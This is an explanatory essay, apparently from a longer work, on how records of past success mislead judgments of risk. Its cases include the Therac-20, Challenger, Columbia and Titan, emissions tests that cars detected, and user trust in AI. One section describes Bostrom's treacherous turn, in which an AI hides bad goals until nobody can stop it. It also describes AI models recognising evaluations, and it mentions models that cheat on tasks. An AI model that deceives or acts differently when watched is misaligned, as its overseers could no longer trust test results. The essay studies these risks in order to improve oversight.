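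After these accidents, a physicist in Chicago found the same fault in a Therac-20. Its fuses blew whenever a new group of students used it, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. The students were entering and editing settings in unusual ways, and hardware interlocks were shutting the machine down before it could hurt anyone. The Therac-20's good safety record therefore reflected the software and the interlocks together. The blown fuses had seemed to be only a nuisance, but they were evidence of how the software performed on its own.

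An interlock can hide dangerous software faults. In a hypothetical case, the software sets up a dangerous beam once in 1,000 treatments and the interlock fails to stop one in 1,000 of those beams, so patients get an overdose once in a million treatments. A group of hospitals could give 100,000 treatments with about a 90% chance of seeing no overdose. Without the interlock, the same software would cause about 100 overdoses in 100,000 treatments.

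Software with years of use behind it usually has fewer faults than new code, so reusing it can be reasonable. But engineers relying on its record need to know what else prevented accidents in the old machine, and whether the new machine has the same protections.

### Looking for a precedent

People who have to act quickly often look for a similar past event and treat the new one the same way. In *Fast and frugal crisis management*, MacGillivray (2014) calls this the **precedent heuristic** and studies it using the records of public inquiries into contaminated water at Walkerton, Sydney and North Battleford. In North Battleford, a Canadian city, the parasite *Cryptosporidium* infected at least 5,800 people in 2001.

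Before the North Battleford outbreak, an operator warned that dirt was not settling out of the water in the settling tank. Others played down the warning partly because the plant had run in the same condition the year before without trouble. MacGillivray does not think this was a false analogy, because the two situations were alike. The mistake was relying on a single precedent, when luck and safety margins could explain why nobody had fallen ill. By the formula behind the rule of three, one success rules out only failure probabilities above 95%.

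The parasite probably came from a sewage plant upstream, and the river may also have carried less of it the year before. If so, the faulty tank had been treating cleaner water during the earlier period. The water plant's supervisor had answered similar concerns at that time by pointing to normal chlorine readings. Chlorine has an excellent record against most waterborne germs, but *Cryptosporidium* resists it.

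Precedents can be a good starting point if people are willing to abandon them. Health officials at Walkerton first assumed food had caused the illness, because food causes most outbreaks with those symptoms. When they learned that the very young and the elderly had bloody diarrhoea, they began to suspect the water, and they issued a boil-water advisory two days before tests confirmed the contamination. In North Battleford, the medical officer assumed a virus was responsible and kept that view for about ten days, while laboratories confirmed more and more cases of the parasite *Cryptosporidium*.

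Inquiries mostly investigate decisions that went wrong, so these cases do not show how often precedents mislead people. Most stomach illness probably comes from the source doctors suspect first.

### Generalising from an AI model's answers

Users of AI chatbots constantly generalise like this, because they ask about new subjects and usually have only earlier answers to go on. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such generalisations, using questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then could revise their estimate after learning how it had answered a different question. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions they kept their original estimate, so people don't treat one good answer as evidence that the model will answer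 every other question well.

A more capable model can give its users worse results if they generalise wrongly about what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Someone who sees the first model fail at calculus uses it only for arithmetic and gets only right answers. Someone who sees the second succeed at advanced calculus may trust it with all three subjects, and if they ask the same number of questions about each, a third of the answers will be wrong.

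They then tested eight real models, from the small Alpaca 7B to GPT-4. A program trained on the survey answers estimated what people would expect of each model after seeing one of its answers. For people who would use a model whenever they were more than 50% confident in it, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.57 out of 1 against 0.47 for Alpaca. For people who needed 99% confidence because errors were serious, GPT-4 came last, with 0.379 against Alpaca's 0.392. That gap is tiny and rests on estimated beliefs, so it is doubtful that GPT-4 was the worst. It is clearer that GPT-4 lost its advantage when errors were serious. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, so their ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

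Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that people make such errors because they assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI. When they gave 414 maths problems to ChatGPT 3.5, it solved 82%, compared with 67% for the average person, and did no better on the problems people found easy than on those they found hard. Participants still expected it to do worse on the harder problems, though their expectations fell only about half as steeply as they did for another person. They also lost more confidence in it after a mistake on an easy problem than after one on a hard problem.

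In a second experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether a human or the AI should attempt a problem, and saw the result each time. The success rates were:

| Type of problem | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for humans | 78% | 66% |
| Hard for humans | 23% | 66% |

After 60 choices, participants had to settle on a policy for assigning ten easy problems and ten hard ones to humans or the AI. The best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI, which would solve about 14.4 of the 20 on average. Giving everything to the AI would solve about 13.2, a fairly small loss. When the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, 34% of participants gave it everything, compared with 15% when the experimenters presented it as a "black box".

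Later work gives the idea mixed support. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it, earning 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. But people who had seen errors on the easiest diagrams bid only slightly less than people who had seen them on the hardest, and the difference could easily be chance. These participants saw ten attempts and a summary of the error rate, while those in Dreyfuss and Raux's first experiment saw a single answer. Perhaps people rely less on their assumptions about difficulty when they have a longer record.

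People also carry their opinion of an AI from one task to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. For every 10 points higher people rated its accuracy at the end of one task, they expected 3 to 4 points more at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational, which seems too strict because real systems that do well at one thing often do well at others, and participants had no way to know that this one's abilities were unrelated.

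Average accuracy can also mislead people. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares an AI's knowledge to the pillars of a bridge. The wider the gap between pillars, the less reliable the answers there. If half of the gaps are 2 metres wide and half are 8 metres, the average gap is 5 metres. But 80% of the distance across the bridge is over wide gaps, so the average gap experienced by someone crossing it is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. In this model, a user whose questions are spread evenly will land in the AI's weak areas more often than a simple average over gaps suggests. Doubling the number of pillars halves every gap, but 80% of the user's questions still fall in the wider ones.

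### A new version needs its own record

A product can keep its name while the system behind it changes, and people may go on trusting it because of what earlier versions did. They may also judge one model by another that a company sells under the same brand. Suppose one model cheats on 8% of the tasks in a test and the other on 63%. Someone who had tried only one and assumed the other was similar could be wrong about its cheating rate by a factor of nearly eight.

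Some of an old record can carry over if somebody compares the versions directly. A new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two give different results, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of uses on which the versions differ

Suppose the old version of a payroll program gets 1 payslip in 1,000 wrong, and the new version produces identical results for 10,000 past payslips chosen at random. By the rule of three, the two versions differ on at most about 3 payslips in 10,000, so the new version gets at most about 1.3 in 1,000 wrong, as long as future payslips resemble past ones. Comparing outputs works less well for a chatbot, because two good answers rarely use the same words, so somebody has to judge whether each difference matters.

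### Records gathered under observation

Some systems can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The test results were accurate only for how the cars ran during a test.

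Passing more tests is weak evidence about a system that usually recognises them. Suppose a system is either good, and never misbehaves, or bad, and misbehaves half of the time when it does not detect a test. Both seem equally likely at first, and the system then passes 100 tests:

| Share of tests that a bad system detects | Chance that it passes all 100 | Probability that the system is bad |
|---|---|---|
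| 90% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 61% | 38% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

If a bad system can tell that it is being tested in about 90 of 100 tests, the ten or so it misses will almost certainly expose it. But if it recognizes every test, the results are worthless as evidence of how it behaves in real use.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to advanced AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines a long period in which more capable AI systems cause fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. But that record comes only from systems too weak to gain anything by turning on their developers. A system that could plan ahead and whose goals conflicted with theirs would have a reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. Bostrom calls the change in behaviour at that point the **treacherous turn**. Good behaviour before then would be about equally likely whether the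 system's goals were good or bad, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

The argument depends on a system being able to hide its goals from the start. Weaker systems with bad goals would probably try to deceive people and get caught, which would warn developers. How much the warning helps depends on how developers respond. If they only train the system until the visible misbehaviour stops, they may remove the bad goals or just make them harder to see.

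Test results can mislead even when a system has no secret plans. If its training rewards good behaviour mostly in situations that look like tests, it may learn to behave well mainly in those situations. In its 2025 system card (a safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the AI company Anthropic found that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested. This does not show that the model behaves worse in ordinary use, but a good result from a model that may have recognised the test is weaker evidence than the same result from one that could not.

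Testers can make tests harder to recognise, or they can examine real use. Researchers discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. AI developers can similarly review a random sample of real sessions, as long as the model cannot distinguish those sessions from the rest.

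## How organisations cut safety margins after repeated success

A good record can also lead an organisation to change the system that produced it. An organisation that has gone years without a failure may decide it is spending too much on safety, so it inspects less often, runs its equipment harder or tolerates damage it once would have repaired. If nothing goes wrong, the cut seems harmless, and the organisation may cut again. Its record then covers several versions of the system, and the one now in use is the least safe.

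Suppose a machine fails on 1 in 1,000 uses. After every 20 uses without a failure, its owners drop a precaution, and each time the chance of failure doubles. An observer who doesn't know about the cuts estimates the chance of failure from the whole record, using Laplace's rule of succession:

| Uses | True chance of failure per use | Observer's estimate at the end of the period | Chance that the record is still perfect |
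|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 0.1% | 4.5% | 98% |
| 21–40 | 0.2% | 2.4% | 94% |
| 41–60 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 87% |
| 61–80 | 0.8% | 1.2% | 74% |
| 81–100 | 1.6% | 1.0% | 54% |

By the hundredth use, the machine is 16 times as likely to fail as it was at the start, yet the observer's estimate of the risk has fallen by more than three quarters. One more cut raises the true risk per use to 3.2%, above the limit of about 3% that the rule of three gives for 100 uses without a failure. The rule gives the wrong answer because all 100 uses were of safer versions of the machine. If the owners keep cutting at the same pace, the chance of at least one failure over the first 140 uses is 93%, compared with 13% if they had left the machine alone.

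Cutting a margin can still be sensible if someone has measured it. Suppose a crane has lifted ten-tonne loads a thousand times. If engineers have found that these loads put a fifth of the breaking strain on its cable, they have good reason to consider a thinner one. If they know only that the cable has never snapped, they can't tell whether the strain is a fifth of the limit or nine tenths.

### Fine-tuning the odds

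Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, called this gradual trimming **fine-tuning**. They argued that it happens because engineers and managers pursue partly conflicting goals while trying to learn from experience. For example, an engineer may add extra strength to a part to allow for unknowns, and a manager with a budget to meet may see that strength as waste once the part has worked many times. People also get used to each new level of risk. Fine-tuning makes success less likely, and Starbuck and Milliken argued that it continues until something serious fails.

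People might hold one of three theories about what one result implies for the next attempt. The first is that neither success nor failure changes the odds. The second is that a success makes another success less likely, while a failure makes success more likely. The third is that a success makes another success more likely, while a failure makes success less likely.

Each theory is right for some systems. The first fits a system whose failure rate is constant and well known. The third fits a system whose failure rate is constant but unknown, since each success is some evidence that the rate is low. The second fits a system that people change in response to results, by dropping precautions after a success and making repairs after a failure. Managers who cut margins because they believe the third theory can therefore make the second one true of their system.

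NASA went through something similar with its unmanned missions in the 1990s, under its "faster, better, cheaper" policy. According to NASA (2013), supporters pointed to Mars Pathfinder, which landed for far less money than the Viking missions of the 1970s, as proof that the new methods worked and the old ones were unnecessary. Failures became more common, and the agency rethought the policy after losing two Mars spacecraft in 1999.

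Along with past success, shrinking budgets contributed to those cuts, as did the 1993 failure of Mars Observer, which NASA had managed in the traditional way. A higher failure rate may have been worth accepting. If one mission with a 90% chance of success costs as much as three with a 70% chance each, the three cheaper missions give 2.1 successes on average instead of 0.9. That argument is much harder to make for crewed spacecraft.

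### The O-rings on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Each shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built from stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each "field joint" between segments. If burning gas leaked through a joint, it could destroy the vehicle.

Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. But in a 1977 test, pressure bent the joint open instead of pushing it closed, so the second ring might lose contact with the metal. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected to the design. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring was not a reliable backup and listed the joint as a single point of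 failure. Shuttle rules required a backup for such parts, but officials waived the requirement in March 1983 and flights continued.

By then one ring had already come back damaged. Over the next three years the damage became more frequent and more serious, and the reasons for accepting it changed:

| Launch | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas ate 53 thousandths of an inch into a ring in a field joint | Nobody raised it at the next flight's readiness review |
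| February 1984 | Gas damaged the first ring in two joints | Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 90 thousandths at most, and a test ring had still sealed with 95 thousandths missing |
| January 1985 | Soot got past the first ring in two field joints, and heat reached a second ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable" |
| April 1985 | The first ring in a nozzle joint lost 171 thousandths and never sealed, and the second lost 32 | Engineers blamed the leak check and raised its pressure |

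In the last case, the damage was almost twice as deep as the calculated maximum. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, explained that the calculation applied only to a ring that had sealed. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, replied that such a large surprise in one type of joint should have cast doubt on the analysis of the other.

The leak check helped cause the ring damage. Before launch, technicians pumped air between the two rubber rings to see whether they held pressure. They later raised the pressure because the putty that shielded the rings from heat could hold the air in and hide a bad seal. But the higher pressure left holes in the putty, which directed jets of hot gas onto the rings during launch. Only one field joint had ring damage in the first nine flights, but more than half of the missions had some after Marshall raised the pressure. The early flights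 were therefore poor evidence about the later ones, even though the joint's design had hardly changed.

Cold weather made the problem worse. The joint was at 53°F (12°C) for the January 1985 launch, the coldest so far. Thiokol then tested how quickly the rubber ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it still had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In flight, the ring had to seal the joint within a fraction of a second.

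In an 18-page briefing in February 1985, Thiokol mentioned cold as a factor. Marshall cut the analysis to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature before it reached NASA's top-level review. In July, Marshall placed a formal "launch constraint" on the shuttle because of the damaged nozzle joint, but Mulloy waived it for each of the next six flights.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast at the launch site, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching Challenger with its joints below 53°F. The engineer Roger Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that Marshall's managers challenged this on a conference call. One of them, George Hardy, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he also said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Somebody pointed out that a flight at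 75°F had also left soot behind a ring, so cold could not be the whole explanation. Boisjoly answered that a colder flight had left far more soot, but he could not say how much riskier the launch would be.

Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager asked the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol withdrew its objection. Lund later explained that the usual burden of proof had switched: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The air was at 36°F at launch, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The Commission put the joint at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

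The people on the call could have made a stronger case from data they already had. They compared only the flights with ring damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. They left out the undamaged flights, just as the investors' comparisons in the selection experiments left out unfunded projects. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in their field joints. Only three of the 20 warmer flights had any known damage, although one of the 20 couldn't be inspected because its boosters were lost at sea. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is only about 1 in 250.

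About half of the warmer flights also had damage if we count the nozzle joints, so temperature was not the only cause. But the full record still gave a good reason to wait for warmer weather, and a delay would have done little harm compared with the risk of launching.

### Feynman on what earlier flights proved

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman asked why NASA's staff disagreed so much about the chance of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight and management at 1 in 100,000. If management's estimate were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

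A launch-range safety official had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people, and that a manned flight's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

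The shuttle's record before Challenger could not have settled the argument. If the chance of disaster on each flight was 1 in 100, the probability of 24 successes in a row was 79%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it was almost 100%, so the likelihood ratio favoured the managers by only about 1.3. The full record is much more informative, because two of the shuttle's 135 flights had ended in disaster by the time it retired in 2011. If the managers had been right, the chance of at least two losses would have been less than one in a million.

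Feynman mainly criticised NASA for taking the safe return of earlier flights with damaged O-rings as evidence that the damage was safe. He compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a player knows the odds and learns nothing from surviving, while each safe flight was weak evidence that the joints could tolerate some damage. But the damage was also evidence against the joints. The designers had expected none, so its appearance showed that they did not understand how the joint worked.

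NASA officials claimed a "safety factor of three" for the shuttle's O-rings because hot gas had eroded a third of a ring's radius, and in tests a ring failed only when it was cut a full radius deep. Feynman compared this to a bridge designed to carry a load without cracking. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. NASA could not explain why erosion varied between flights, so it could not rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

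Feynman found the same decline in standards in the shuttle's main engines. Originally, a part qualified for a given running time only if two samples had each run twice that long without failing. When turbine blades began to crack, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. They had last seen uncracked blades at 1,100 seconds, so the cracks could have started well before the new limit. Some officials then argued that only a broken blade should count as a failure. By that definition, he observed, no engine had ever failed.

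### Whether managers knew what they were risking

The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risks "apparently because they 'got away with it last time'". According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, the Commission believed that the managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Many readers of its report took this to mean that managers had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

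The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident as a case of misconduct but changed her mind after reading NASA's records (*Theorizing disaster*, 2004). She found that actions she had taken for rule-breaking had followed NASA's rules. For example, the words "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, appeared in engineering charts for many other parts of the shuttle. No flight could be free of risk, so NASA required engineers to decide which remaining risks were acceptable.

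Vaughan found a process she calls the **normalisation of deviance**, in which a group gradually accepts departures from its own safety standards as normal. Each time a ring came back damaged, engineers first treated the damage as a possible danger. They then analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and flights continued. The next safe flight seemed to confirm their analysis, and that analysis became a precedent for accepting the next damaged ring. Pressure to save money and meet deadlines made it harder to stop and redesign the joint. Senior reviewers relied on summaries that left out most of the doubts, so they could not easily correct the engineers.

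Vaughan rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because she thinks the staff sincerely believed their analysis had shown the joints to be safe. The engineers who opposed the last launch had helped write the earlier assessments that accepted the damage. Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable with flying in normal conditions, which is consistent with Vaughan's view.

Other evidence is harder to fit with her account. She argues that Boisjoly's July 1985 warning of a "catastrophe" sounded routine to colleagues because NASA used the word as an official category for hundreds of parts. But he also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. Another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a report that October with the word "HELP!" and told colleagues that the company should stop shipping boosters.

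The waivers are similarly ambiguous. Vaughan found that a launch constraint at NASA required an extra review, and that a waiver recorded the review's completion. But by Marshall's own definition, a constraint was supposed to stay in force until someone had fixed the problem or had good reason to think it would not happen on the next flight. The nozzle rings showed heat damage on five of the six flights for which Mulloy waived the constraint. Staff may have followed a procedure that no longer stopped launches when the problem was unresolved.

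Vaughan is probably right that most of the people involved did not think they were gambling with the crew's lives. Feynman's criticism still holds because it doesn't depend on their intentions. They took too much comfort from flights that had ended safely, and sincere people who follow the rules can make that mistake too. Whether they were reckless or honestly mistaken matters most for deciding what to do afterwards. If a few reckless managers caused the accident, NASA could prevent another by replacing them.

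### Columbia

NASA replaced the managers responsible, but the pattern repeated. Foam from the shuttle's fuel tank had struck the spacecraft on many flights, although its design did not allow for this. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the strikes posed no threat to the flight. In January 2003 a piece of foam hit Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven crew members. Vaughan's *System Effects* recounts that a few days later the programme's manager held up a similar piece of foam and doubted that foam was the cause, saying "We were comfortable with it".

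Vaughan worked on the Columbia investigation, which found that NASA had made many of the changes recommended after Challenger but had not given its new safety office the intended authority. Safety staff at each NASA centre still got their funding from the programmes they were meant to check. Different people made a very similar mistake 17 years after Challenger, which is good evidence that replacing individuals was not enough.

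Accepting small faults often turned out well, which helps explain why the habit was hard to break. The space shuttle was an experimental vehicle, and many of its parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission. Staff had judged many of these problems acceptable, and only two of them destroyed a shuttle.

### The Titan submersible

The loss of the submersible Titan also followed earlier successes and ignored warnings. The company OceanGate used it to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. Titan imploded during a dive in June 2023, killing all five people on board, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025). It had completed 13 successful dives to the wreck in the previous two years, the BBC reports.

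If the risk were the same on every dive, 13 successes would rule out only a chance of disaster above about 21% per dive. But the risk may well have been rising. Titan's hull was made of carbon fibre, whose layers can separate under pressure, so each successful dive could have weakened the hull and reduced its safety margin while making its record look better. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* found that OceanGate had never checked whether the finished hull was as strong as its design assumed. The company therefore did not know how long the hull would last under repeated deep dives.

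OceanGate had reasons for concern before its submersible's last dive. The Coast Guard found that an earlier hull had made more than 150 loud cracking noises on a single dive in 2019, according to Fox News' *Damning details revealed in OceanGate submersible final report*. The company later found a four-foot crack in that hull and built a new one. In 2022, passengers in the replacement heard a loud bang. Chief executive Stockton Rush said at the time that the vessel had shifted in its frame, but Coast Guard investigators concluded that layers of the hull had separated.

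OceanGate's sensors measured strain and sound in the hull, and the strain readings changed after the bang. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, blamed the company's inadequate engineering and its flawed analysis of these readings (NTSB, 2025). Titan made seven dives with a damaged hull before it imploded (Popular Science, *OceanGate's 'Titan' went on 7 dives with a damaged hull before implosion*), and anyone counting safe returns would have recorded seven more successes. The Coast Guard also found that OceanGate never abandoned a dive because of a warning from its monitoring system, according to The Jerusalem Post.

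These findings show that OceanGate kept diving despite signs of damage and without knowing the hull's limits, but not that it did so because earlier dives had succeeded. Rush may have reasoned that way, but he may also have misread the data or put the business first. Titan is therefore good evidence that a successful record can hide a weakening system, and weaker evidence that success made its operator careless.

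### Whether organisations learn more from failure

In a 2010 study, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found that companies and agencies that launch rockets into orbit learned more effectively from failed launches than from successful ones, and that the lessons of failure lasted longer. One likely reason is that a launch failure is public and expensive, so somebody investigates it and finds a specific fault to fix, whereas a successful launch gives no clue about which part came closest to failing.

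People sometimes learn more from success than from failure. In a 2013 study by Diwas KC, Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino, 71 heart surgeons learning a new technique improved more after their own successes than after their own failures, though they learned more from colleagues' failures than from colleagues' successes. People may find it easier to blame bad luck for their own failures than for someone else's. In 2019 experiments by Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach, people learned less from being told they had answered a question wrongly than from being told they were right. Each question had only two possible answers, so either kind of feedback showed which one was correct. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach think failure hurts people's self-esteem, which makes them stop paying attention.

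These findings are compatible with the rocket data. A surgeon can privately decide that a patient was unusually ill, but an agency whose rocket explodes usually has to explain why. Organisations probably learn most from a failure when they have to investigate it and the investigators have no need to protect their own reputations.

Organisations may forget the lessons of a crisis. Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler developed a theory of organisational forgetting from the two shuttle disasters and tested it on data from the pharmaceutical industry. According to the CU Denver Business School (2016), they found that firms focus on safety after a crisis and then gradually shift their attention to other goals, which allows another crisis to happen. Polidoro (2016) adds that a lull in highly visible failures can turn managers' attention to costs and schedules.

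The safer an organisation is, the longer it usually goes between failures. An agency that launches eight rockets a year and loses 1 in 100 will average more than twelve years between failures. By then, many of the people who remember why the agency introduced a precaution will have left, and their successors will know only that it costs money and that nothing has gone wrong.

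## How users' trust in automation and AI grows with each success

Individual users also cut safety margins after repeated success, usually by checking less. Someone who at first checks every answer from a new program may check only the odd-looking ones after a few weeks of correct answers. Psychologists call insufficient checking of an automated system **complacency**. It can lead to **overreliance**. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as accepting a system's output when it is wrong or giving a system a task it should not have. Trust is an attitude and overreliance is a behaviour, so people can have one without the other. For example, a lawyer who is short of time may file an AI-written brief without trusting it much.

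### How trust reduces checking

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes a loop in which each correct output raises the user's trust, and the user then puts less effort into checking. If nothing bad seems to follow, the time saved encourages the user to check even less. This makes the user less likely to see an error that would break the loop.

Suppose 2% of a program's outputs are wrong, and its user notices an error only by checking. Over 100 outputs, the results would be:

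| Share of outputs the user checks | Errors caught, on average | Errors accepted, on average | Chance that the user sees no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0 | 13% |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 36% |
| 25% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.8 | 82% |

The program is equally good in every row, but only users who check a lot of its outputs are likely to see an error.

Users can be right to check outputs less often. If a check takes one minute and a missed error wastes half an hour, checking is worthwhile only if more than 1 output in 30 is wrong, and a user whose error rate is lower would be right to stop. If a missed error wastes ten hours, the threshold falls to 1 in 600. In either case, the user has to keep checking some outputs to know the error rate.

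To test the loop, Reichenbach and colleagues had 88 engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When a fault occurred, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis, which the students could check by opening the relevant gauges and graphs. They had learned to diagnose faults without the aid, and the experimenters had warned them that it was imperfect and that they should always check its diagnoses. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Half of the students had also seen it fail once at the start.

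| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | Followed the wrong diagnosis, no earlier failure seen | Followed the wrong diagnosis, earlier failure seen |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing an earlier failure cut the share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis from 20.4% to 4.5%. The number of earlier successes made no significant difference. Among the students who worked with the aid for longer, those who had seen no failure trusted it more and opened slightly less of the information they needed, 92.0% compared with 97.4%. But neither group checked significantly less as the successes accumulated. The experiment supports a link between trust and checking, but it doesn't show that checking declines with each success. Two hours may have been too short for a decline to appear, especially among students who had just received training and a warning.

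Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had looked at all the information they needed to reject it, but four of those five seemed not to have taken it in. A supervisor therefore can't tell from a log of completed checks whether anyone was paying attention.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

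After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. Some of the constant automation performed poorly, so complacency may depend more on a steady record than on an excellent one. People with no other tasks noticed failures very well with either kind, so they were able to monitor the automation but seem to have moved their attention elsewhere when they were busy.

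*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, also gives attention the central role. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, Bailey (2004) concluded that when a system is highly reliable, complex tasks and long experience may severely impair people's ability to notice unexpected problems. Watching a reliable system less closely is partly a sensible use of limited attention, since a busy person has little reason to keep checking something that always works.

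Complacency usually reduces the benefit of a more reliable machine without cancelling it. Suppose a machine mishandles 10 events in 1,000 and its operator catches 80% of the errors, so 2 get through. A better machine mishandles 1 event in 1,000, but its operator is less attentive and catches only 20% of the errors, so 0.8 get through on average. This makes the system 2.5 times as safe instead of ten times. Even if the operator caught nothing, only 1 error would get through, which is still fewer than before. Making a machine ten times as reliable increases the overall danger only if the share of errors the operator misses grows more than tenfold, for example from 1% to 20%.

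### Half an hour of assisted driving

Some driver-assistance systems steer the car and keep its distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and step in when necessary. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested this arrangement on a track in Sweden. After 30 minutes of smooth driving, the car ahead changed lanes to reveal a stationary obstacle, and the participant's car did not react. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle, although they were looking at it.

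*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), a later analysis of the same drivers, describes the experiment in detail. The automation was only simulated, with a safety driver in the back seat, and the obstacle was either a garbage bag or a balloon shaped like a car. Beforehand, the experimenters told drivers that the system had limitations and gave objects in the lane as an example. Drivers who looked away too long got a reminder. The obstacle first came into view about 11 seconds before the driver's car would reach it, disappeared behind the lead car, and reappeared with about three seconds left.

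Having to hold the wheel did not help, as nine of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on it crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46. About half of those who crashed never started to steer, and none of them braked. Victor and colleagues concluded that attention also has a mental part, because drivers have to understand that they need to act as well as look at the danger.

Most of the drivers who crashed had apparently been waiting for the car to act. In interviews, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to respond. After the drive, participants also rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle the obstacle. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust. The other 30 participants reported medium or low trust.

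However, they gave these answers after the event, and someone who has just hit an obstacle may find it easier to say they trusted the car than to admit they reacted slowly. All 76 drivers had the same smooth half hour, so comparing them can't show how much of their trust came from it. Some may have arrived expecting a modern car to stop for anything. The 28% applies only when there is an obstacle and the system ignores it, so it is not a crash rate for ordinary driving.

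### Accepting advice from AI

People's trust in an AI can change from one answer to the next. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tracked these changes while laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. The AI was simulated and gave doctors the right diagnosis about 71% of the time, close to the 74% doctors scored alone.

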